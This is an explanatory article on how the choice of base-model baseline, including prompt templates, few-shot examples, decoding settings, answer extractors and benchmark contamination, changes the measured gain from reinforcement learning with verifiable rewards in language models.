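# Choosing the base-model baseline when judging what reinforcement learning adds to a language model

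## How a gain from reinforcement learning is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Pretraining produces a base model. In studies of reinforcement learning, the term means the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from which reinforcement learning starts. This checkpoint has usually had no instruction tuning, the extra training on requests and good replies that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

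The standard method for mathematics and code is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024). The model answers a question whose correct result is known. A program compares the two and returns a reward, in the simplest version 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, and training adjusts the model to raise the average reward. Under GRPO, the algorithm used in many of these studies, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer's reward, minus the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The base model therefore has to answer correctly some of the time for training to improve it.

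Reinforcement learning can produce very large gains. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied it directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without instruction tuning first. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% at the start of the run to 77.9%.

Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or brings out ones it already had "remains contested" (*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026). Guo and colleagues themselves credit pretrained checkpoints with "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, go further and argue that current RLVR only raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, since base models catch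 up when given enough attempts at each problem (measured by pass@k). *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's response can bring it close to its RL-trained counterpart. However, experiments in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) indicate that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach behaviours the base model almost never produces. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, thinks the question has no general answer because it depends on what the particular base model can already do.

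Much of this dispute rests on comparisons between two scores, and the lower one, the base model's, is easy to change. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (which anyone can download) with about 1 to 32 billion parameters, tested on mathematics. DeepSeek-V3-Base is an outlier in size, with 671 billion parameters.

### One question through an evaluation

An evaluator has to make several decisions before scoring a model's response to a question such as "What is the sum of the first 20 odd numbers?", whose answer is 400.

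The first is the template, the fixed text, if any, around the question. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used two in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The simple one labels the question and the answer and adds "Let's think step by step". The more complex one uses chat markers, special tokens that separate the user's message from the assistant's, and includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box (a LaTeX command that draws a frame around the result). Guo and colleagues' template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering, and includes an instruction to put the reasoning and the answer inside separate tags.

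The evaluator may also put solved examples before the question. A prompt with these examples is called few-shot, and a prompt without them is called zero-shot. The Tulu 3 evaluation uses eight examples for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the evaluator chooses a method for picking one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and lower values favour the most likely tokens more. Yue and colleagues sampled at 0.6.

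The model writes until it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, allowed 3,000 tokens in their main comparison of base models. Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384, and *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) allowed 32,768. A solution that needs 4,000 tokens to reach "400" most likely fails under the 3,000-token limit and may pass under the others.

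Suppose the model reaches the correct answer and ends with "so the sum is 400." An extractor, the program that finds the final answer in the text, still has to locate it. The mathematics scorer in *DUET* (2026) reads the last box, but this response has no box. The Tulu 3 extractor for GSM8K takes the last number, which is 400 unless the model goes on to pose and solve another exercise, about the first 30 odd numbers, in which case the extractor takes 900. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) counts only the final 300 characters of a response.

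*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) describes a real case in which the base model Qwen2.5-7B and its RL-trained successor answered a multiple-choice science question about a runner's average speed. Both chose option B, which is correct, but the base model gave its answer in a plain sentence and the trained model put the letter in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong and the trained model right.

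The last step is grading. A strict comparison of characters would reject "20²" as an answer to the odd-numbers question, while a program that checks algebraic equivalence would accept it. With either method, each answer is scored 1 or 0, and the average over all questions is the model's accuracy. With one sampled answer per question, this estimates pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. A single run is noisy on small benchmarks, so Zeng and colleagues also averaged 32 samples per question on the AIME.

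Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to draw out a model's abilities: the prompt, the examples, the sampling, and sometimes tools or a little extra training. A baseline is the base model's score under one stated set of these choices.

### The gain as a difference

If e1 stands for all the settings used on the trained model and e0 for all those used on the base model, then

reported gain = acc(RL model, e1) − acc(base model, e0)

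where acc is accuracy. Papers tend to quote the left-hand side and leave e0 to an appendix. Some invented round numbers show why that matters. Say the trained model scores 80% and nobody touches it again.

| Settings for the base model (e0) | Base model | RL model | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable chat template, extractor reads only boxes | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Bare question, extractor reads only boxes | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
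| Four solved examples, extractor reads any stated answer | 75% | 80% | 5 points |

All three gains are correct subtractions. Write e* for the best settings anyone has found for the base model, and the reported gain splits in two:

[acc(RL model, e1) − acc(base model, e*)] + [acc(base model, e*) − acc(base model, e0)]

With the bottom row as e*, the 40 points in the top row split into 5 and 35. Better handling of the base model would have produced the 35 without any reinforcement learning. The 5 is also provisional, since a better e* may be found.

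In published work, e0 and e1 sometimes differ. For most of their main results, Zeng and colleagues decoded the base models greedily and sampled the trained ones at temperature 1.0. On the AIME, they also sampled both kinds of model 32 times per question under the same settings. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-run score rose from 13.3% before training to 40.0% after, a gain of 26.7 points, while its 32-sample average rose from 8.6% to 24.0%, a gain of 15.4 points. Chance probably explains a good part of the difference between these gains, because the 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. Still, the two gains would give readers rather different ideas of what the training did.

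One remedy is to set e0 equal to e1. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave both models the same zero-shot prompt, with no solved examples for the base model, because examples might themselves affect its reasoning. That choice is defensible, and it makes their finding that base models catch up harder to dismiss. However, the shared prompt is generally the one used during training. Equal settings measure how much training changed the model's behaviour under that prompt, but not how much of the change a better prompt would have produced without training, which is the question of the elicitation gap.

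Giving both models a prompt that suits the base model could understate the gain. Base models are commonly prompted with solved examples, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that such few-shot prompts "consistently" make its RL-trained model worse.

### Why a bad setting costs the base model more

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model continues the text it is given until it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches its length limit. A mathematics question could plausibly be followed by an answer, but also by another question, as on a worksheet, or by a forum post about the homework.

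Liu and colleagues gave six base models 500 questions from the MATH dataset with no template and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. A suitable template made the Llama and DeepSeek models answer more often, so for these models, whether the test measures mathematical ability depends partly on the wording around the question.

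A separate difficulty, which Zeng and colleagues found, is that base models early in training often keep generating irrelevant text instead of stopping. In one example, a problem about multiples of 3 and 4, the base model's output begins with what looks like a garbled instruction, followed by a stray chat marker and the start of a list of multiples of 3.

RLVR corrects all of this in the trained model, because a misplaced answer earns nothing during training, just like a wrong one. The Tulu 3 developers openly report that they trained on GSM8K questions with the same eight solved examples they use in evaluation, and on MATH questions with the evaluation's own answer-checking logic. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a response that did not end properly lost 10. Zeng and colleagues likewise tested their models with the template from training. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, models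 trained at a high temperature also needed a high one at test time, and greedy decoding often made them repeat themselves.

A gain can therefore include the repair of damage the evaluator caused. Liu and colleagues describe how a poorly matched prompt template can badly damage a base model's reasoning at the start of training, which reinforcement learning then rebuilds. On the training curve, this recovery looks the same as new learning.

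RL-trained models can also be mis-scored when they are tested outside the setup they were trained in. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* reports that DAPO-32B, an RL-trained model, learned to put its result after the word "Answer:", while the paper's evaluation code looked for a boxed answer first. This problem is less common for trained models than for base models, because evaluators usually look up the trained model's own prompt, as that paper did, and a base model has no official prompt.

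### The starting checkpoint is also a choice

Even with e0 settled, "the base model" can mean quite different things. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and the final tuning, using a smaller, more selective dataset. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document theirs in full in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-trained on another 100 billion, and then trained on long documents. They included instructions and thinking traces (written-out reasoning) in the mid-training data to prepare the model for later stages, but they still call the result of all three stages Olmo 3 Base.

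Qwen2.5, the Alibaba model family behind much of the research on RLVR, seems to be a similar case, though its training data are not public. Zeng and colleagues attribute its ability to follow instructions to synthetic data in pretraining. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question in Liu and colleagues' test without a template, and the researchers suspect that the pretraining text contained questions joined to their answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base is closer to a traditional base model, though not entirely one. Its developers did not deliberately add synthetic data, but they report that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

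A base model's starting point affects how good a training recipe looks. Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models with the same hyperparameters, though they gave the weaker ones easier problems and some of them simpler prompts. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B went from 39.7% to 79.2%, a gain of 39.5 points, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 88.2% to 91.7%, a gain of 3.5. On the harder MATH500 problems, Qwen gained more than Llama (13.6 points against 9.4), so the GSM8K results alone would give a misleading picture of how much the method helps each model. Qwen had little room to improve on GSM8K and more existing ability to build on in MATH500.

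A well-prepared starting model can shrink or enlarge the gain measured from reinforcement learning. *OctoThinker* (2025) found that Llama models responded poorly to reinforcement learning, jumping to final answers too early and repeating themselves, until extra mid-training rich in reasoning made them a suitable starting point. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025), a controlled study with synthetic problems, also found a benefit from mid-training. For the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems outside the training distribution. Whether one credits that difference to reinforcement learning depends on which checkpoint one calls the base.

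Some studies use a baseline from an even later stage of training. Tulu 3 applied RLVR to models that had already been through instruction and preference tuning. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 3.3 points on GSM8K, from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter version stayed at 93.5%. Yue and colleagues used pretrained models for mathematics but instruction-tuned ones for code and images, where training directly from a base model tends to be unstable. Sometimes outsiders cannot compare a model with its base because the base was never released. Ettinger and colleagues note that this is the case for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B.

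## Prompt templates and solved examples in the prompt

The same checkpoint's score can vary widely with the wording around the question. Liu and colleagues got scores ranging from 0% to 69% with one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same 500 problems just by changing the template or adding solved examples. Some base models answer only when given a template, while others do much worse with one.

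### How a template gets a base model to answer

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a template works by making an answer the most likely continuation. The R1 template, the conversation format from the DeepSeek-R1 work, does this in ordinary English. It ends with the user's question, followed by the assistant's name and the tag that opens the reasoning, and text that starts this way rarely continues with a second question.

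The Qwen-Math template relies on chat markers instead. These help only if the model learned in training what usually follows them. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of how reinforcement learning changes a model's internal workings, used this template for models that support the markers. It used the R1 template for Llama-3.1-8B because that model has no pretrained chat markers.

Liu and colleagues tested six base models with both templates and with a bare question. For each model, they treated the prompt that most often got it to attempt an answer, right or wrong, as the most suitable. This was the R1 template for Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base, and the bare question for Qwen2.5-7B and both sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. With its most suitable prompt, every model produced correct answers often enough in eight attempts for reinforcement learning to have something to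 reward.

### Four baselines for one checkpoint

The share of responses that attempt an answer doesn't measure accuracy, so Liu and colleagues also scored the two Qwen2.5-Math models on five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC (another set of competition problems), MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. They used greedy decoding and added a fourth prompt with four solved examples. In the same paper, Oat-Zero-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after reinforcement learning with the Qwen-Math template, scored 80.0% on MATH-500 and averaged 51.4% across the five benchmarks. Subtracting the base model's scores under each of the four prompts gives four different gains.

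| Prompt for the untrained model | MATH-500 | Gain to 80.0 | Five-benchmark average | Gain to 51.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 0.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen-Math template | 50.6 | 29.4 | 26.5 | 24.9 |
| Four solved examples | 61.6 | 18.4 | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| No template | 69.0 | 11.0 | 38.2 | 13.2 |

The paper misprints the AIME score behind the bottom row, measured without a template, as 0.2. It should be 20%, or six correct answers out of 30, which gives the printed average of 38.2. A score of 0.2% would give an average of 34.2, and it is impossible with one answer per question.

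The two plausible figures for the gain are 29.4 points, which compares both models under the template used in training, and 11.0 points, which compares the trained model with the best score anyone got from the untrained one. The 80-point figure is not credible. Removing the template supplies 18.4 of the 29.4 points without any training. The recovery rate, which is the share of the reinforcement learning gain that a change to the base model's elicitation reproduces, is therefore 63%.

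The share of the gain due to the template differs a lot between benchmarks. It is 47% on the five-benchmark average (11.7 of 24.9 points) but only about 12% on AIME 2024, where the untrained model got five answers right with the template and six without it, and the trained model got 13. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the 12% is very rough, but it suggests that the template accounts for much more of the gain on the easier problems than on the hardest ones.

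The ranking of the baselines also depends on the benchmark. Four solved examples scored 11 points higher than the Qwen-Math template on MATH-500 but lower on average, mostly because of AIME and AMC. Liu and colleagues' headline improvement of "about 60%" from dropping the template is relative to the four-example average. The average without a template was 38.2, about 1.6 times the four-example average of 23.8, a difference of 14.4 points.

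Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found nearly the same thing with a longer token limit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 without a template and 50.6% with its official chat template. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B fell further, from 67.6% to 40.0%.

Giving the model only the question does not work for every base model, though. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.6% on MATH-500 that way, probably much more because it failed to answer than because it was weak at mathematics. Using one prompt for both model families, even for the sake of fairness, would put one of them at a serious disadvantage. It seems better to choose the prompt separately for each base model and to report the alternatives.

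Some later work does use the higher figure as its baseline. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trains models on 13 templates at once so that they depend less on any single one. Its listed baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B matches Liu and colleagues' no-template scores on all five benchmarks.

### Training under a mismatched template

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately under the R1 template, the Qwen-Math template and no template. Before training, its average scores were 7.9%, 24.2% and 33.1%, respectively. After training on a suitable set of questions, all three versions reached about 40%, so their gains were roughly 32, 16 and 7 points.

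About 25 of the 32 points gained under the R1 template only brought the model back to the level it had already shown on bare questions. Liu and colleagues call this rebuilding an ability that the template had destroyed. "Destroyed" is a little strong, because all three runs began from identical weights, which a prompt cannot change. The model still had the ability but didn't show it under the R1 template.

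The repair does take real training, however. Liu and colleagues varied both the template and the training questions, which ranged from a mixed set of 57,000 down to 2,000 basic algebra problems. With the R1 template, accuracy leveled off lower when the question set was narrow. With the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on the harder tests, even though its grade-school problems are far easier than the test questions.

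Liu and colleagues conclude that, when the mismatch between template and model is small, reinforcement learning mainly strengthens reasoning the model already does correctly instead of adding knowledge. This is reasonable, since grade-school problems can hardly teach competition mathematics. The template can also distort findings about training data. A researcher who tested only the R1 template might decide that a wide range of questions is essential, while one who tested only the Qwen-Math template might decide that the range hardly matters.

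### What solved examples add

Solved examples serve the same purpose as a template, but by demonstration. If a prompt contains four questions with worked solutions and then a fifth question, the natural continuation is a fifth solution. The examples also show the model how long a solution usually is, what style it has and how it states the result.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of the solved examples help by blanking them out in GSM8K prompts. Accuracy fell when they replaced the questions with "xxx" and fell further when they also replaced the solutions, but it stayed above the zero-shot level until they removed the remaining phrase, "So the answer is". Much of the benefit came from showing the model how to format its final answer, because the standard scoring code often misread the answers in zero-shot responses.

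After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, examples rarely raised the accuracy of recent models such as Qwen2.5-7B and mostly lowered it on the harder MATH problems. In most settings, replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference, so these models probably made little use of the examples. Worked solutions by much stronger models gave higher accuracy than ordinary ones but seldom beat a zero-shot prompt. Examples did substantially raise the accuracy of LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and the small LLaMA3.2-1B, even under corrected scoring, which suggests that the examples supplied reasoning steps these models had trouble producing alone.

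All of these models were instruction-tuned, which limits what the study can show about baselines. A tuned model already answers questions, so there is less for solved examples in the prompt to correct than in a base model like Llama-3.1-8B.

Examples can also hurt a base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 22.5% on AMC and 3.3% on AIME with four examples, but 45.8% and 20.0% with the question alone. One possible cause, which Liu and colleagues did not test, is that the model copies the short style of the worked solutions on problems that need longer ones. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar effect in Ministral-8B, where examples seemed to push the model towards oversimplified reasoning.

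"Few-shot" covers many different settings. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reviews earlier findings that reordering the examples can cause large swings in accuracy, and that the best order for one model often fails on another. Using hundreds of examples reduces the problem, but mathematics evaluations normally use four to eight. A paper that reports a "4-shot baseline" without printing the examples therefore omits something that affects the score.

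### Whether prompt sensitivity persists

Researchers knew that prompt wording and formatting affect scores well before reinforcement learning on base models became popular. Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only superficial features of prompts, such as separators, capitalization and spacing, and some models' accuracy changed by up to 76 points, according to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026). *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes another 2024 evaluation, of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Llama-2-70B-chat, a model tuned for conversation, scored 45 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

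Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt templates comes from crude scoring rather than from the models. Rigid matching, for example, rejects correct answers worded differently. They tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 templates on six benchmarks, and concluded that modern models are more robust to templates than researchers had believed.

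On mathematics benchmarks, prompt templates mostly make little difference to models that have already had instruction tuning. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 72.8% on MATH-500 without a template and 72.2% with one, whereas the base version lost 27.6 points with the template. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a boxed-answer prompt with an R1-style prompt that uses thinking and answer tags, on four instruction-tuned models. Most differences were within about 3 points, and the larger ones went in both directions. With the tags, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped from 92.3% to 85.3% on GSM8K, while Qwen3-4B rose from 43.2% to 50.4% on OlympiadBench.

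Better grading is unlikely to raise a base model's score in the same way, since a grader can't find an answer in a response that doesn't give one. Grading errors may still partly explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0% under the R1 template, because Liu and colleagues' results don't separate missing answers from answers the grader misread.

The problem persists in recent work. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions, giving each model one solved example, with and without its chat template. The template lowered accuracy for all six, usually substantially. An earlier study's code had applied the template to three models that did better without it. Evaluators who rely on a developer's official template can therefore get a weak baseline without noticing.

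### Why Qwen2.5 does so well on bare questions

There are two main explanations for Qwen's high score without a template, and they affect how far one should trust it.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining text included questions joined to their answers. Its developers did use question-and-answer pairs from chat models in pretraining. If each answer directly followed its question, a question without a template would match the pretraining text more closely than one with a template.

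An experiment in the same paper gives this some indirect support. Liu and colleagues took a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pretraining and trained it further on text that joined questions with their answers. Its MATH-500 score before reinforcement learning fell from 18.4% to 0.6%, presumably measured with the R1 template they used for training. After reinforcement learning, it reached 50.0%, compared with 38.0% for the version not trained on the joined text. The added text lowered the starting score but raised the final one, which resembles the R1 template's effect on Qwen.

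The other explanation is contamination, meaning that the pretraining data may have included test questions. In the AAAI version of *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this by giving models only the first part of each problem. When given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question about perfect powers word for word, then solved it.

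| First 60% of each problem as the prompt | MATH-500: rest reproduced exactly | MATH-500: correct answer | LiveMathBench: rest reproduced exactly | LiveMathBench: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench serves as the control because the version used in this test came out after the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen could no longer complete the questions on it. Mathematical skill or good guessing would not easily explain that drop, so there is a strong case that Qwen2.5 had seen many MATH-500 questions. Larger models may also memorize more. In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 questions from the same prompts, and Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6%. The post-trained Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4%, which suggests that the test can miss contamination in a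 model later trained to behave like an assistant.

However, contamination does not explain the template's effect. Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on whole questions from tests it could hardly complete from memory, averaging 16 samples per question. It scored 9.5% without the template and 5.8% with it on LiveMathBench, 6.9% and 3.5% on the 2025 AIME, and 11.4% and 8.9% on Minerva Math. These scores are low, but the relative losses are in the same range as on MATH-500, where the score fell from 68.5% to 48.8%. If the template only blocked memorised answers, it should have made little difference on the unfamiliar tests.

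The two explanations also overlap. Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data included online collections of benchmark problems with their solutions, and such collections are text that joins questions to answers.

### Random rewards and the contamination dispute

Several groups had found that Qwen's mathematics scores rise under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are random or favour wrong answers, while Llama's hardly rise. To explain this, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to the score it had achieved without a template before training. They take this as a sign that the model was recalling answers. Training that only adapted the model to the template would also produce this result, whether or not the test had leaked.

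To separate memory from skill, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained the model on those with 5 and 10 steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best. They conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains why bad rewards work on MATH-500.

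Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, disagree, arguing that bad rewards can work on any task the model is already good at, which they judge by whether it finds a correct answer within several attempts. Their best evidence is a set of puzzles about newly defined operations. Qwen2.5-7B could not complete any of them from a partial prompt, yet its score rose from 27.2% to 53.6% with random rewards and to 82.4% with correct ones. The arithmetic experiment can't refute them, because long calculations with many decimal places are both new to the model and difficult for it.

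Their results are somewhat mixed. On a second uncontaminated set where they also consider Qwen strong, random rewards raised the score from 17.2% to 30.8%, but rewarding incorrect answers lowered it to 12.8%.

*Mirage or Method?* reports a baseline of 40.8% on MATH-500 for untrained Qwen2.5-7B, which raises a further doubt because it is close to the 40.0% that the rival team measured with a chat template and far below the 67.6% they measured without one. Training with random rewards raised the score by 16.7 points to 57.5%, still about 10 points below the untrained model's score without a template. Training with correct rewards raised it to 71.0%, 3.4 points above that score. These comparisons between papers are approximate because the two teams used different settings. Still, a rise on MATH-500 is weak evidence about contamination, for either side, if changing the prompt can produce a larger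 one.

### Whether to use the high baseline

If pretraining on questions and answers explains Qwen's score, the high baseline is the right one, because the model can already solve those problems before reinforcement learning. A lower score under a chat template would then understate its ability. The name "base model" is still questionable, since Liu and colleagues consider these checkpoints already close to instruction-tuned ones.

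Contamination makes the high score a poor measure of mathematical ability, but it doesn't justify returning to the low one. The trained model retains the answers the base model memorized, so they raise its score too. An invented example with 100 questions, 40 of them leaked, shows the effect on the gain.

| Correct answers | 40 leaked questions | 60 new questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, chat template | 20 | 20 | 40 |
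| Base model, no template | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Trained model | 40 | 36 | 76 |

Against the no-template baseline, the gain is 6 points on the whole test and 10 points on the new questions (from 50% to 60%). The whole-test figure understates the effect of training because the base model had no room to improve on the leaked questions. Against the template baseline, the gain is 36 points on the whole test but about 27 on the new questions. Here the whole-test figure is too high, because part of the gain comes from reinforcement learning restoring answers the model had already memorised.

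A bad template therefore adds a second error instead of cancelling the first. An evaluator who suspects contamination should change the test and keep the best prompt. Wu and colleagues in effect recommend this when they call for uncontaminated benchmarks and more than one model family. If only MATH-500 results are available, the gain over the no-template score is still the safer estimate of how much training added on that test, but it may understate how much the same training would add on problems the model has never seen.

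## Answer formats and the programs that read answers

A good prompt gets a model to answer, but the model scores only if the extractor finds the answer. In the runner's-speed question described earlier, an extractor that read only boxed answers missed a correct answer.

### How extractors miss correct answers

Lyu copied several extractors from public repositories, including four that read multiple-choice answers. Two of these read only the last box in a response. The extractor published with Qwen2.5-Math usually looks for a box first and then searches the rest of the text for a letter. The one in simple-evals, OpenAI's evaluation code, looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter.

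On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, a box-only extractor found an option letter in about 31% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses, while the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found one in about 90%. With simple-evals, the trained models scored exactly 0% in 14 of 25 comparisons, because they put their answers in boxes and Lyu's prompts did not ask for the "Answer:" line that simple-evals looks for.

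Extractors can also give credit by accident. The extractor in the training code of Open-Reasoner-Zero, another RL project, returns the whole response if it finds no boxed answer. Lyu graded multiple-choice answers by their first character, so a response that began with the word "Answer" counted as choosing option A.

### Why reinforcement learning moves the answer

The reward program in RLVR also has an extractor. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a question, all eight reach the right number, and two of them put it in a box. If the reward requires the box, those two score above the group's average. The update then makes boxes more likely, but it doesn't reward better arithmetic, because the arithmetic was right in all eight responses.

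In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with two different rewards and measured accuracy with a scorer that reads only the number after four hash signs (####). When the reward required the correct number to follow the hash signs, accuracy rose by 62.7 points, averaged over three training runs. When the reward accepted correct answers with or without the marker, accuracy rose by only 7.3 points. That second figure is imprecise, since individual runs ranged from a loss of 10.4 points to a gain of 21.9, but most of the original gain depended on requiring the marker.

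The gain also depends on which format the model tended to use before training. In one pair of runs, the model gained 69.1 points when the researchers requested and rewarded hash signs, but only 6.9 when they requested and rewarded a box, the format it already tended to use. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, which rarely produced either format before training, gained about 30 points with each.

The format also changes early. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracks a model's features over 600 training steps, where features are patterns of activity inside the model that respond to particular kinds of text. About 86% of the total increase in feature strength happened in the first 50 steps, mostly in features that respond to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around answers.

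### Format gain and format share

To measure how much of a gain comes from format, Lyu scored the responses of a base model and its RL-trained successor twice. The first scoring used a public answer extractor, and the second used a fixed extractor that applies the same rules for finding a stated answer to both models. Since the responses stay the same, any difference between the two results comes from how the answers were extracted.

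reported gain = acc(RL model, h) − acc(base model, h)

fixed-extractor gain = acc(RL model, ω) − acc(base model, ω)

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain ÷ reported gain

The fixed extractor accepts a letter that is in a box, alone on its line, or after a cue such as "option", "Answer:" or "the answer is". A response with none of these counts as wrong.

The runner's-speed question comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On 500 of these questions, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 30.6 points as measured with a box-only extractor, but by 9.8 points as measured with the fixed extractor on the same responses. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, and the format share is 68%.

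Even 9.8 is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the base model had chosen the correct option, usually by writing it out in full on a separate line. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor can read these answers, and with it the base model scores 87.0% instead of 78.4%.

| Extractor | Gain on the same ARC-Challenge responses |
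|---|---|
| Last box only | +30.6 points |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | +9.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math (box, then letters in the text) | +1.0 point |
| simple-evals ("Answer:" line) | −1.8 points |

Lyu also had language models grade the responses to 80 of these questions, and both tested models scored 90%. Reinforcement learning may have improved the answers on this benchmark very little or not at all.

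### How much of the gain is format overall

Lyu's main result covers ARC-Challenge and two broader multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Researchers often cite gains on tests like these as evidence that training on mathematics improves a model in other fields. Across 46 comparisons, each combining a model pair, a benchmark, a prompt and an extractor, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. The format share, which is the total format gain divided by the total reported gain, was 82%.

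The 46 comparisons involve four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Three of the pairs start from Qwen models and account for 98.5% of the total reported gain, so the 82% figure almost entirely reflects Qwen2.5 results.

The fixed extractor is Lyu's own design, which could bias the result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being told which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. Their readings gave a format share of 77%. They found answers in about a tenth of the responses where the fixed extractor found none, and those answers were correct more often for the trained models. The sample is too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ.

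The 82% figure includes only comparisons where the public extractor reported a clear gain. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported change lowers it to 75%. The extractor has a bigger effect. The format share was 85% and 83% for the two box-only extractors but 56% for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text.

Across all 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt in the study, including the mathematics tests, the median gap between the highest and lowest gains from different public extractors was 15 points, or about 10 without simple-evals. A paper that reports a gain without naming its extractor therefore omits a choice that can matter as much as the prompt.

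### Where the format share is small

The 82% figure does not apply to ordinary mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the responses with a readable answer contained a box, both before and after training, so a box-only extractor measured almost no format gain. Some extractors that can fall back on the last number in the response measured smaller gains than the fixed extractor.

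Lyu also tested Qwen2.5-32B and a model trained from it with DAPO, a different RL recipe, and found a format share of 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The 32B base model boxed its answer in 99% of responses when asked to, and the DAPO model did so in only 15% when not asked, so training had not created the difference in habits behind the 7B result. Lyu had declared before the test that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. But this pair also differs from the others in its training recipe and the lab that made it, so size may not be the reason for the low share.

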